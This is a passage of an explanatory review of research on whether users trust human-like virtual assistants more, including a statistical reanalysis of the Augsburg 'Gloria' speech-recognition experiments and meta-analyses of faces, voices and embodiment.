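# Trust in Human-Like Virtual Assistants and the Effect of Explanations in Words

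## What does it mean to trust a virtual assistant, and when is that trust deserved?

A virtual assistant is software that helps a user through conversation, by text or voice. Early examples such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa used narrow machine learning to recognise a request and speak a reply. Newer assistants such as ChatGPT run on large general-purpose models. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes this newer kind as able to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user across many areas of life. The more kinds of question people ask an assistant, the more often they have to decide whether to believe the answer.

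Some assistants use only text in a chat window, and others speak. An embodied agent appears as a character with a face or body that can speak and gesture. All of them can have social cues, which are features that people associate with humans, such as a name, a voice, a smile, small talk or the word "I". A chatbot named Emma that writes "I" and asks how the user's day went has three social cues, even without a face.

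Human-like design means the social cues that a designer builds into an assistant. Perceived human-likeness is how human-like a user finds the assistant, and the two can differ. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, found a similar gap between design and perceived intelligence. They showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. Users who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more things, but they did not reliably think it was more intelligent. The experiment varied only functions, so it doesn't show how people interpret a smile or a name. It suggests, though, that experimenters who add a face should check whether users find the assistant more human-like.

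People often say that users trust a virtual assistant more when its manner is human-like, and that explanations in ordinary language make an assistant trustworthy. Researchers at the University of Augsburg, among others, have tested the first claim with a talking on-screen character. Whether either claim is true depends a good deal on what "trust" means.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most research on AI takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (2004), by the engineers Lee and See. For a virtual assistant, this means that trust is a user's attitude that the assistant will help in a situation where it could fail them. Because trust involves this risk, a user hardly needs it to ask for a fact they can check at a glance, but they do need it to ask whether two medicines are safe together when they have no pharmacist to consult.

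Reliance is what the user does, such as following the assistant's advice. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that comes before reliance. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that the effort of using it outweighs the benefit.

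People can also use an assistant heavily without trusting it. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A medical student among them asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. He did not become more cautious, and told the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Interviews with 51 people can't show how common this is, but they do show that heavy use is poor evidence of trust.

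In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who reported more trust in the AI system also agreed with its advice more often (a correlation of .425, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in agreement). But within each group that saw the same kind of explanation, those who reported more trust tended to agree less often, clearly so in two of the three groups. Such a reversal can arise when the groups differ in their averages, so the correlation across all participants is misleading on its own.

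Trustworthiness, in turn, is the assistant's actual competence, honesty and fit with the user's interests, whatever the user believes. What users have to go on is their own estimate of it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, give the example of a person who sees a chatbot write excellent poetry again and again and concludes that it is highly competent. The conclusion may be fair for poetry. It says little about tax law. (Some philosophers hold that people can only rely on machines and never trust them, but the psychological research uses the word in the broader, everyday sense.)

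### What trust rests on

The usual account of how people form this estimate predates chatbots. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, wrote about managers and employees. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor that party, which puts it nearer to an intention than Lee and See's attitude. On their model, a person's trust depends partly on a general propensity to trust and partly on three judgements about the other party:

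- Ability: does the other party have the skills for this particular domain?
- Integrity: does it keep to principles that the person finds acceptable?
- Benevolence: does it want to do good to the person, apart from any profit to itself?

Their example is an employee choosing a mentor. A mentor with deep knowledge of the company may have no attachment to the employee, so it would be unwise for the employee to confess mistakes to them. A kind mentor without that knowledge could seriously damage the employee's career. The three judgements can vary separately, and a serious doubt about any of them can undermine trust.

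Lee and See adapted the model to machines by replacing ability with performance (what the system does and how reliably), integrity with process (whether its way of working suits the situation), and benevolence with purpose (why the designers built it and whether that aim fits the user's). A system's purpose can suit a user without the software wishing anyone well. Gabriel and colleagues accordingly separate trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its alignment with the user's interests, and they add that users also place trust in the developer. They imagine a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her taste. The assistant may be perfectly competent at booking flights, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access.

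In their Reddit experiment, Mao and colleagues also measured how human-like people found the assistant. After the analysis controlled for perceived intelligence, people who saw the assistant as more human-like rated its benevolence higher, but there was no reliable difference in their ratings of its ability or integrity. This is a correlation from a single survey, so it can't show that human-likeness caused the higher benevolence ratings. If the pattern holds, a single overall trust score would hide it, and users could feel more positive about an assistant without learning anything about how often it is right.

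### When trust fits the assistant

Lee and See's main idea is that trust should match what the system can do, so more trust is not always better. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. This illustrates over-trust, which is more trust than a system's trustworthiness warrants. In another example, paper-mill operators trusted automated controllers too little, so they rejected them and lost the benefits.

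Lee and See name three ways trust can match an assistant's capability well or badly. Calibration is the overall correspondence between trust and capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a mediocre assistant nearly as much as an excellent one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A user with high specificity might accept an assistant's summary of a contract but check the dates it worked out from the same document. Appropriate trust therefore varies with how trustworthy the assistant is in each case.

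People can judge whether an assistant deserves their trust only if they have evidence of its reliability. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed consistently right models 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without that feedback, the right models' advantage disappeared, and participants were persuaded by the wrong model 48% of the time and the right one 38%. The researchers call this trust, but the percentages measure reliance.

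### What the measures miss

The most widely used questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers have usually reversed the ratings of the unfavourable statements and then averaged all 12.

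The questionnaire does detect large differences. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people videos of an automated vehicle and a chatbot. A chatbot that answered basic questions correctly scored 4.57 for trust, while one that made mistakes such as ranking 50 above 5,000 scored 2.00. Errors in real advice are rarely so easy to spot. In the same data, trust and distrust appeared to be related but separate attitudes, which means a user can be confident in an assistant and wary of it at once. The researchers therefore recommend scoring the two separately instead of averaging them.

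Expert reviewers in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) point out that the scale's makers did not report how they turned lists of words into statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original version skews answers towards the positive. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), participants read short descriptions of AI systems, including a virtual assistant that helps choose a phone plan. Their scores were closely related to whether they said they would follow the system's recommendation, but they did not have to follow it, so the result concerns intentions rather than behaviour.

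Many experimenters instead ask a single question, such as "How much do you trust this assistant?" It takes seconds to answer and barely interrupts a task, which is useful when trust may change from minute to minute. But a single rating can't separate ability from benevolence, and results are hard to compare between studies when researchers write their own questions. The phone-plan researchers offer a three-item version of the questionnaire as a compromise.

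Economists prefer to measure trust with money, using a trust game. A player receives a sum and decides how much to hand to a partner. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the partner chooses how much to give back. The player risks losing whatever they hand over, so the game comes close to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. But a player who is generous or likes taking risks may hand over a lot without much trust. The game also measures trust that a partner will share, which is quite different from trust that an assistant has its facts right.

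Researchers can also count what users do with the assistant's advice. Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with measures of this kind and concluded that trust ratings don't reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Simple counts are also limited, because a user who agrees with correct advice may have known the answer already. Most of these studies therefore collect the user's own answer first. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that use this first answer. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the assistant's. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the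 distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who first says 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5.

### An example with 100 questions

Suppose an assistant answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. User A follows all 100 answers. User B follows 78 of the right answers and 7 of the wrong ones.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
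| Over-reliance (wrong advice followed) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Good advice missed | 0 of 80 (0%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Correct final answers | 80 | 91 |

B gives up 2 correct answers but avoids 13 mistakes, a net gain of 11. If both then filled in the questionnaire, A, who never saw reason to object, might circle sixes for "reliable" and "dependable", while B, who caught 13 of the assistant's mistakes, might circle fours. A researcher whose goal was higher trust would consider A's result better.

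The rate of agreement would not help much either, because it does not show which answers a user accepted. B agrees with the assistant 85 times. A user C who followed 85 answers picked at random would have the same rate, but on average would accept 17 of the 20 wrong answers and reject 12 of the 80 right ones. B's answers before seeing the advice also matter. If B had already chosen the right option on 60 of the 80 questions that the assistant got right, the advice could only have corrected B on the other 20, and it did so on 18.

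A may know that the assistant is right 80% of the time, which is good calibration overall, but be unable to tell which answers are wrong. If A would get only 60 right alone, A is sensible to follow every answer. To do as well as B, A would need information about the individual case, from knowledge of the subject or from something in the answer itself.

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods meant to supply such information by showing why a model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Scharowski and colleagues endorse the view that XAI should aim to increase trust in systems that deserve it and distrust in systems that don't.

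## Where does the claim that human-like assistants are trusted more come from?

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022) reviewed 58 studies of how people respond when an AI system explains itself. In a short passage on digital assistants, which cites only three works, they write that users trust a virtual assistant more when it is more human-like and interactive. They cite two papers for this, by Katharina Weitz and four colleagues at the University of Augsburg. They add that an interactive agent that combines XAI methods with suitable language "can make a system trustworthy", citing the later Augsburg paper and a chatbot called Chat-XAI.

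In *Chat-XAI*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed a chatbot that explains an AI model without being asked and tells users how confident the model is in a given result. It also collects users' requests so that its designers can learn what else people want to know. The abstract reports that the chatbot explained AI effectively in a preliminary evaluation. It mentions no measure of trust, no face or voice, and no comparison between a more and a less human-like version, so the evidence that human-like assistants are trusted more has to come from Augsburg.

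### Ten words and a character called Gloria

Weitz, Schiller and colleagues reported an experiment with 30 people in *Do you trust me?* (2019) and a larger version with 60 people, using the same task, in *Let me explain!* (2020). Later work often cites the second paper as 2021 because it appeared in the journal's 2021 volume.

Each participant spoke ten English words into a microphone, one at a time: "dog", "four", "happy", "core", "on", "right", "eleven", "two", "seven" and "cat". A neural network tried to recognise each word. It had been trained on recordings of 35 words, which did not include "core" or "eleven". It could only choose from those 35, so it was certain to get these two wrong. The researchers included them so that participants would see explanations of mistakes as well as of correct guesses.

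After each word, the screen showed the network's guess, its confidence score, and a spectrogram (a picture of sound with time running across and frequency running up). An XAI method called LIME coloured the areas that counted towards the guess green and those that counted against it red. Few people can read a spectrogram, so the researchers gave written instructions and marked where each phoneme (a unit of sound, such as the "s" in "seven") began and ended. When the network guessed wrong, participants saw coloured spectrograms for its three most likely guesses. For "core" and "eleven", none of the three could be the right word.

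In the 2019 experiment, 15 people saw only this screen. Another 15 also saw Gloria, a 3D character with a synthetic voice, moving lips and gestures. The research team had written Gloria's lines in advance, and the software picked a suitable one each time. Some lines acknowledged the recording ("Ok the system got that!"), some described how sure the network was, and some named the phoneme that had helped the guess most. The 2020 paper included two more groups of 15. One read Gloria's comments as text in a separate window, and the other heard them without seeing a character. Across the four groups, the social cues increased from none to a name and a conversational manner, then a voice, then a face and body.

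At the end, all participants filled in the 12-statement Trust in Automation questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. Those who had met Gloria also rated the character.

### The scores

Trust in the system rose in the order that Weitz and colleagues had predicted:

| Group (15 people each) | Mean trust (1 to 7) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 4.48 | 0.86 |
| Text | 4.89 | 0.95 |
| Voice | 5.12 | 0.79 |
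| Embodied agent | 5.42 | 0.69 |

They tested the prediction with a linear contrast. This method gives the groups the weights −3, −1, 1 and 3, in order, and adds up the weighted means. If trust doesn't rise from one end to the other, the sum should be close to zero. Here it was:

3 × (5.42 − 4.48) + (5.12 − 4.89) = 2.82 + 0.23 = 3.05

That is 3.19 times its standard error (t = 3.19, p = .001), so chance alone would rarely produce it. The effect size was f = 0.42, where f compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. Group membership accounted for about 16% of the variation in trust scores.

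Participants' answers to open questions fit the scores. They praised Gloria's facial expressions, voice and gestures, and found the remarks about phonemes supportive. Some in the embodied group said Gloria's pointing helped draw their attention to the spectrogram. Many participants also wanted more explanation in words. One asked for "a verbal explanation of why some sounds were not understood", and others wanted to compare their recording with one the network had recognised, or to ask questions.

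### The two papers appear to share 30 people

The participant descriptions suggest that the 2019 experiment and the 2020 paper support the claim with the same sample, although the 2020 paper cites the experiment as earlier work with similar results. The 2019 group without Gloria and the 2020 no-agent group each had 15 people, 12 of them men, with a mean age of 27.27 (standard deviation 5.19). The 2019 group with Gloria and the 2020 embodied group each had 10 men and a mean age of 28.2 (standard deviation 8.6). The no-agent trust score is also the same in both papers, at 4.48 (standard deviation 0.86).

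One number seems to count against this. Weitz and colleagues gave the 2019 group with Gloria a mean trust score of 5.12, whereas the embodied group of 2020 scored 5.42. But 5.12 doesn't fit the statistics printed next to it, which are t = 3.29 and g = 1.17. (The second figure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups in units of their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.) The standard deviations are 0.69 and 0.86, so the calculation goes as follows:

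- The pooled standard deviation is √((0.69² + 0.86²) / 2) = 0.78.
- The standard error of the difference is 0.78 × √(2/15) = 0.285.
- The correction factor for g is 0.973.

| | If the mean is 5.12 | If the mean is 5.42 | Printed in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from 4.48 | 0.64 | 0.94 | |
| t (difference / 0.285) | 2.25 | 3.30 | 3.29 |
| g (difference / 0.78 × 0.973) | 0.80 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

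The paper also prints the mean for each of the 12 statements, which allows a second check. Reversing the scores for the five unfavourable statements and averaging all 12 gives 5.42 for the group with Gloria and 4.48 for the group without. So 5.12 is almost certainly a misprint, and the two papers match on every figure they share.

Adding two new groups to existing data is a reasonable way to extend an experiment, but it means the second paper does not independently confirm the first. The linear trend in particular depends mostly on the earlier data. Of the 3.05 points in the contrast, 2.82 come from the gap between the no-agent and embodied groups, both already reported in 2019. The 30 new people contribute the other 0.23.

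Another problem is that Weitz and colleagues probably recruited the text and voice groups later, since they used the effect size from 2019 to settle on 60 participants. If so, people were not randomly assigned to the four groups. The new groups were slightly younger, with mean ages of 25.7 and 25.0, and they could differ from the original groups in ways that nobody recorded.

### Does each added cue raise trust?

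In their discussion, Weitz and colleagues write that they verified three separate hypotheses: that text from an agent raises trust, that speech raises it further, and that a visible body raises it further still. The linear contrast doesn't test these steps one by one. A simple comparison of neighbouring groups, using the published means and standard deviations, does:

| Step | Rise in trust | t | 95% confidence interval |
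|---|---|---|---|
| No agent to text | 0.41 | 1.24 | −0.27 to 1.09 |
| Text to voice | 0.23 | 0.72 | −0.42 to 0.88 |
| Voice to embodied agent | 0.30 | 1.11 | −0.25 to 0.85 |

With 28 degrees of freedom, t has to reach 2.05 to be significant at the usual 5% level, or 1.70 if the test is only for a rise. None of the three comes close. Every interval includes both zero and rises of more than 0.8, so any given cue could have no effect or a large one. An experiment would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.30 with scores this spread out.

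The contrast would have been significant even if trust had fallen at one of the steps. Suppose the text group had scored 5.12 and the voice group 4.89, so that adding a voice lowered trust. The sum would be 2.82 − 0.23 = 2.59, and t would be 2.71, which is still clearly significant. A significant linear trend therefore shows that trust is higher with an embodied agent than with no agent, but it is weak evidence about how trust changes in between.

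That overall difference of 0.94 points (confidence interval 0.36 to 1.52) is fairly solid for a study of this size. But the embodied group had spoken comments as well as a human-like character. These comments pointed out which phoneme mattered and gave the network's confidence, while the no-agent group had to work this out from the screen. Weitz and colleagues stress that Gloria added no new information, which is strictly true because the coloured spectrogram already contained what she said. However, a sentence that picks out the relevant part helps someone who has never seen a spectrogram, and about two-thirds of the 60 participants had no experience of audio processing. Some of the extra trust may have come from this guidance, and a written caption with no name or personality might have had the same effect.

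A better test of human-likeness is to compare the text and embodied groups, because both received the same comments. Their trust scores differ by 0.53 (t = 1.75, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 1.15), which is just significant in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided test. The comparison is still imperfect, because Gloria's gestures directed people to parts of the picture, which text in a separate window could not do. The result can reasonably be read as a hint that voice and body together raise trust, but it would be worth testing in a larger study before building on it.

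### What people were trusting

The questionnaire items refer to "the system". In this experiment that should mean the speech recogniser, and Gloria's lines also refer to "the system" as something separate from Gloria, but participants may not have distinguished between the two. When participants rated Gloria directly, the voice group gave the highest average ratings for trustworthiness, likability and clarity, and was also the keenest to interact with Gloria again. The embodied group gave the highest rating only for helpfulness. Adding a face and body was therefore associated with more trust in the recogniser but less trust in Gloria. The groups are small and Weitz and colleagues report no tests of these differences, so the lower trust in Gloria may be noise. Still, it doesn't fit well with the idea that a more human-like agent earns more trust, which then passes to the system behind it.

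Across the 12 statements rated in the 2019 study, the five unfavourable ones averaged 1.53 with Gloria and 2.87 without, while the seven favourable ones averaged 4.67 with Gloria and 4.01 without. About three-fifths of the gain in the overall score therefore came from people being less suspicious. After correcting for the number of tests, Weitz and colleagues found that people with Gloria thought the system less deceptive, were less wary of it and agreed more that they could trust it. They also rated it as more reliable (4.73 against 3.60), but this difference was just short of statistical significance. There was no reliable difference in how dependable they found the system or how confident they were in it, and the group with Gloria rated its integrity slightly lower.

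If trust and distrust are separate attitudes, as Scharowski and colleagues suggest, Gloria mainly reduced distrust. Whether this was good depends on whether the distrust was reasonable, which we can't judge from the experiment. Failing on two words out of ten hardly makes a speech recogniser deceptive, so some of the suspicion in the no-agent group was probably misplaced. But every group used the same network, and Gloria did not make it any better at recognising words.

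Gloria also made no significant difference to how people rated the explanations (p = .495). Weitz and colleagues asked everyone whether the coloured spectrograms were sufficient, and the average answer was around 4 out of 7. The voice and embodied groups gave somewhat higher ratings, which the researchers attribute to a possible halo effect, where a good impression in one respect affects judgement in another. The significance test is hard to interpret. The paper reports it as F(1, 58), but a comparison of four groups of 15 should have 3 and 56 degrees of freedom. The reported figures would fit a test for a steady rise across the groups, which could miss other patterns. Trust rose without a matching rise in these ratings, so better explanations are not an obvious reason for the extra trust.

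The experiments also did not measure reliance. The recogniser gave no advice, and participants made no decision that depended on it. They knew which word they had said, so they could see at once whether the network was right, and its mistakes did them no harm. The task therefore involved almost none of the risk that makes trust necessary. The scores may indicate how people would treat an assistant that gives medical or financial advice, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

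Weitz and colleagues also drew on a more ambitious suggestion from the researchers Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, that human-like explanations help people form a correct picture of a system and adjust their trust to fit it. Testing this would require both a good recogniser and a poor one, to see whether Gloria made people better at telling them apart. The Augsburg experiments had only one recogniser, so they could show whether trust rose but not whether it better matched the recogniser's quality.

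### How the review goes further

Haque and colleagues turn these results into a general rule about virtual assistants. Gloria was an assistant only in a limited sense, since the character used prepared sentences to comment on another program's output. Under this rule, trust also rises as a system becomes more interactive, but neither experiment varied how interactive Gloria was. Participants asked for more interaction, but that doesn't show how it would affect their trust.

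Elsewhere in the review, Haque and colleagues write that a virtual assistant's voice, facial expressions and gestures enhance trust. The experiments can't separate the effects of these features, because the voice, face, moving lips and gestures always appeared together. The papers report only that participants liked each feature, and people may well like a face that has no effect on their trust.

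The review goes further still in recommending that virtual assistants explain themselves through an agent's face, voice and gestures, and in stating that such an agent can make a system trustworthy. The questionnaire recorded what people believed about the recogniser, but to make the recogniser itself more trustworthy, Gloria would have had to help it recognise more words.

Some of this looseness was already in the Augsburg papers. Weitz and colleagues often write "trustworthiness" where they mean trust, and they present the three steps as verified. Elsewhere they are more careful, calling their findings first indications and saying that knowing how design influences trust could make people more alert to such methods. The review leaves these cautions out. It also credits the 2019 paper with a remark about hiding personal data for privacy, a subject the paper does not discuss. Reviewers covering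 58 studies in ten fields can't examine each one closely, so a reader who wants to rely on a sentence about virtual assistants should check the experiments.

### A null result from 1999

An older experiment, reported in *An empirical study on the trustworthiness of life-like interface agents* (Van Mulken, André and Müller, 1999), tested whether giving an interface a persona makes it seem more trustworthy. According to both Augsburg papers, it found no significant increase. Elisabeth André worked on all three studies. Haque and colleagues didn't take the experiment into account in their review. They searched for terms such as "explainable artificial intelligence" and "AI trust", and the oldest study they included dates from 2008.

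Like van Mulken and colleagues before them, Weitz and colleagues suggest that the characters of 1999 were not good enough. Animation and synthetic speech had improved a great deal in 20 years, and participants rated Gloria well, especially in the voice and embodied groups. This explanation is plausible, and if it's right, the effect should be at least as strong with today's far more convincing voices and faces.

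However, neither Augsburg experiment compared a crude character with a lifelike one. The closest comparison is between voice alone and voice with a body, where the rise of 0.30 could easily be chance. The two sets of results may not conflict, because a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no effect, and a modest effect of a persona could appear in one small experiment and not in another. To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to give people the same task and comments, and change only how lifelike the character is.

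## Which human-like features raise trust, and by how much?

The Augsburg experiments added several features at once, and their groups of 15 were too small to show what any one feature did. Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies and so cover thousands of participants. In these, human-like design has a small to moderate positive effect on average, but some of the averages mix trust with other responses.

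### The average effect

*The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) combined 800 results from 142 papers, with 41,642 participants in total, in which experimenters made a text chatbot more or less human-like. The average effect was g = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.44), so the average user of a human-like version responded more favourably than about 64% of those who used a plainer one. If trust scores were as spread out as in Augsburg, this effect would be about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, compared with the gap of 0.94 points between Gloria and no agent.

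Klein's average covers trust and other "social responses", including attitudes, perceptions, feelings, rapport and behaviour, so a chatbot that people like better but trust no more would still raise it.

In health care, *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 experiments with 4,525 people in total. Each compared a chatbot that had some social skill, such as empathy, humour or small talk, with one that had less of it. People evaluated the more skilled chatbots more highly (g = 0.45, interval 0.24 to 0.66). Evaluation covered any perception of the chatbot, including how likeable or helpful it seemed, so it is also broader than trust. The effect on use, which includes actual engagement and the intention to use the chatbot, was only 0.11 (interval −0.05 to 0.26). Qin and colleagues left out embodied agents,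 and their search ended in December 2023, so most of these chatbots were probably much less fluent than current ones.

*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust across 62 studies with 18,878 people. Voice, movement and personality each had a moderate correlation with trust too. (By convention, a moderate correlation is around 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The overall correlation was stronger for agents without a physical body than for robots, and stronger when the agent acted as a servant than as a partner. Most virtual assistants have no physical body and act as servants.

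An earlier meta-analysis, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023), gives a separate figure for each type of cue. It combined 44 studies of trust, with 4,147 participants in total. Its definition of "robot" was broad, so the search included chatbots and voice assistants. The last column of the table converts its correlations (r) to Cohen's d, using d = 2r / √(1 − r²). Cohen's d is nearly the same measure as g.

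| Social cue | Correlation with trust (r) | Equivalent d |
|---|---|---|
| All cues together | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.28 to 0.35 |
| Appearance | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Voice | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Face, including eye gaze | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.35 to 0.58 |
| Language | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Movement | 0.20 to 0.31 | 0.41 to 0.65 |

The averages are given as ranges because some studies reported only that a result was "not significant". Xu and colleagues calculated each average twice, once counting these results as zero and once leaving them out. Even the highest correlation, 0.31, would account for less than 10% of the variation in trust.

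Xu and colleagues describe their results more positively in the abstract, reporting medium-to-large effects of faces and movement on social presence (the feeling of being with someone) and trust. The large effect, r = 0.69, is for faces and social presence, and comes from a single study of 24 people. They also excluded studies that measured trust through behaviour, such as how people shared out money, so their trust figures are based on self-reports.

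### What an average can hide

The effect of making a particular chatbot friendlier could be far from the average of g = 0.36. The confidence interval around that average only shows how precisely the average is estimated. With enough studies, the interval can be very narrow even if human-like design helps a lot in some of them and does harm in others.

Klein's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the effects vary:

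- The interval extends about 0.085 either side of the average, so the standard error is 0.085 / 1.96 = 0.043.
- Klein had 199 datasets. If each counted equally, the variance of their results would be 199 × 0.043² = 0.37.
- A typical dataset had 209 people, and chance alone would give its result a variance of about 4 / 209 = 0.02.
- That leaves 0.35 for real differences between studies, or a standard deviation of about 0.6.

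If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% would fall between about −0.8 and 1.5, and roughly a quarter would be below zero. This is approximate because a meta-analysis doesn't weight every dataset equally, and a few extreme results could produce much of the spread. The same calculation for Qin and colleagues' evaluation result gives a standard deviation of about 0.5, if all 25 experiments contributed to it. In both cases, the spread of the effects appears to be larger than the average effect.

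Researchers often report this variation as I², the percentage of the differences between results that chance doesn't explain. In Xu and colleagues' analysis of social presence it was about 86%, above their 75% threshold for considerable variation. They tested whether participants' age, the year of publication or the presence of a physical robot explained it, and found that none did.

Part of the variation presumably comes from differences in what was compared. One experiment on a "human-like voice" might compare a recorded human with a synthesiser, while another might compare any voice with text. When a study had several versions, Xu and colleagues compared the most human-like with the most machine-like, which is a bigger change than most designers would make. The choice of studies also matters. *Talking body*, a 2024 experiment on voices and bodies, cites a meta-analysis of 78 robot studies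 that found a medium effect on trust, whereas Xu and colleagues found a small one. It therefore helps to look at exactly what each experiment changed.

### Faces

People seem to trust an assistant somewhat more when it has a human-like face. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2008 experiment by Li Gong in which people trusted a computer more when its face looked more human.

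Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, tested six versions of a medical chatbot's screen. Each version showed a real woman's face, a cartoon woman or an abstract icon, with a reply that either did or didn't acknowledge the patient's feelings. The layout, colours and structure of the information stayed the same. Both the more human picture and the empathic wording raised trust and people's stated intention to use the chatbot. The two cues also reinforced each other.

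Participants rated trust, so the result is about more than liking. But they looked at still images of imagined consultations and never asked a question of their own. Each person also saw all six versions, so they could fairly easily guess what the researchers were comparing and answer accordingly. The experiment is best read as evidence about first impressions, because a user who has had ten answers from a medical chatbot can judge it by those answers as well as by its picture.

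Ouyang and colleagues varied how human the face looked but not its expression, so their experiment can't show whether a smile would raise trust. *Talking body* describes an earlier experiment in which an agent with a "smiling voice" gained more trust, and kept it even when people had evidence that the agent didn't deserve it.

### Voices

Cohn and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments on voice, with 2,165 American adults aged 18 to 90. Participants believed they were using a language model, but the questions and answers were fixed. They clicked to ask 20 questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking, including one about the safe temperature for cooked chicken. Everyone read the answers, and half also heard them in a synthetic female voice.

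People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate, although the words were identical. The increase was larger for health questions and smaller for questions about medications and careers. Overall, people with and without the voice gave similar ratings for how trustworthy the system was, how risky a wrong answer would be, and whether they would check the answer elsewhere. The conclusion about whether a voice raises trust therefore depends on which is measured, perceived accuracy or trustworthiness.

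The voice also made the system seem more human-like, by less than one point on a scale with a maximum of 25. Participants who found the system more human-like rated it as much more trustworthy, whichever version they had used. But adding the voice didn't change the overall trust rating, so this correlation isn't evidence that designers can raise trust by adding a voice.

Cohn and colleagues also review older experiments in which people did report more trust when a system had a voice. In one of them, by Adam Waytz and colleagues (2014), people "drove" an automated car that either had no voice or was called Iris and spoke with recorded human speech. They trusted Iris more. The name and the voice always came together, so either could explain the difference. Recorded human speech may also have more effect than a synthetic voice.

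The kind of voice can affect behaviour too. In an experiment by Ilaria Torre and colleagues (2018), participants invested money in a system that spoke with one of several British accents. They invested more with a standard southern accent than with a Liverpool or Birmingham one, but only when the system was giving them good returns. Results like this make it hard to say how much a given voice raises trust. The match between voice and face can also matter. Xu and colleagues describe a study in which people reported more trust in a computer character when a machine-like face had a machine-like voice than when the two didn't match.

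### Gestures and a visible body

Movement had the highest correlation with trust in Xu and colleagues' table, but much of that evidence is about robots. People have some reason to think a robot works well if it moves its arms smoothly, but they can infer much less from an animated character's gestures about the model that writes its answers. The correlation may therefore not apply to virtual assistants.

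The most relevant test for an assistant keeps the voice and adds a body. In Augsburg, adding a body came with a rise of 0.30 points in trust, which could easily have been chance. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) reports lower trust with a body. Participants talked with an assistant based on a language model and rated their trust in it at an average of 7.5 out of 10 when it had only a voice and 7.05 when it appeared as a virtual human. They also rated the voice alone as more effective (8.15 against 7.2). The difference in trust is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the researchers present the averages only as description, so it may also be noise. Neither result gives designers much reason to expect a body to raise trust.

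Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, showed 165 people videos of a talking hospital avatar in a nurse-like uniform. It ran on GPT-4o and took its answers from the hospital's own brochures. On a scale from 0 to 6, viewers gave it 3.92 for trust when they imagined being a patient and 4.31 when they imagined being a relative. Both ratings are above the midpoint, but we can't tell whether the avatar's human-like appearance raised them, because everyone saw the avatar. The same answers in plain text might have scored just as well.

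Clean comparisons are scarce partly because researchers who build their own embodied agent often end up changing the voice or the answers too. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that adds an animated character to a commercial voice assistant and leaves everything else the same. Its developers write that the effect of adding a body to a voice still has to be tested in experiments, and that researchers shouldn't assume a more human-like voice will change behaviour either. They cite a four-week randomised trial that compared text with two kinds of voice and found no significant difference in loneliness or in how much people socialised.

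### Names, "I" and a warm manner

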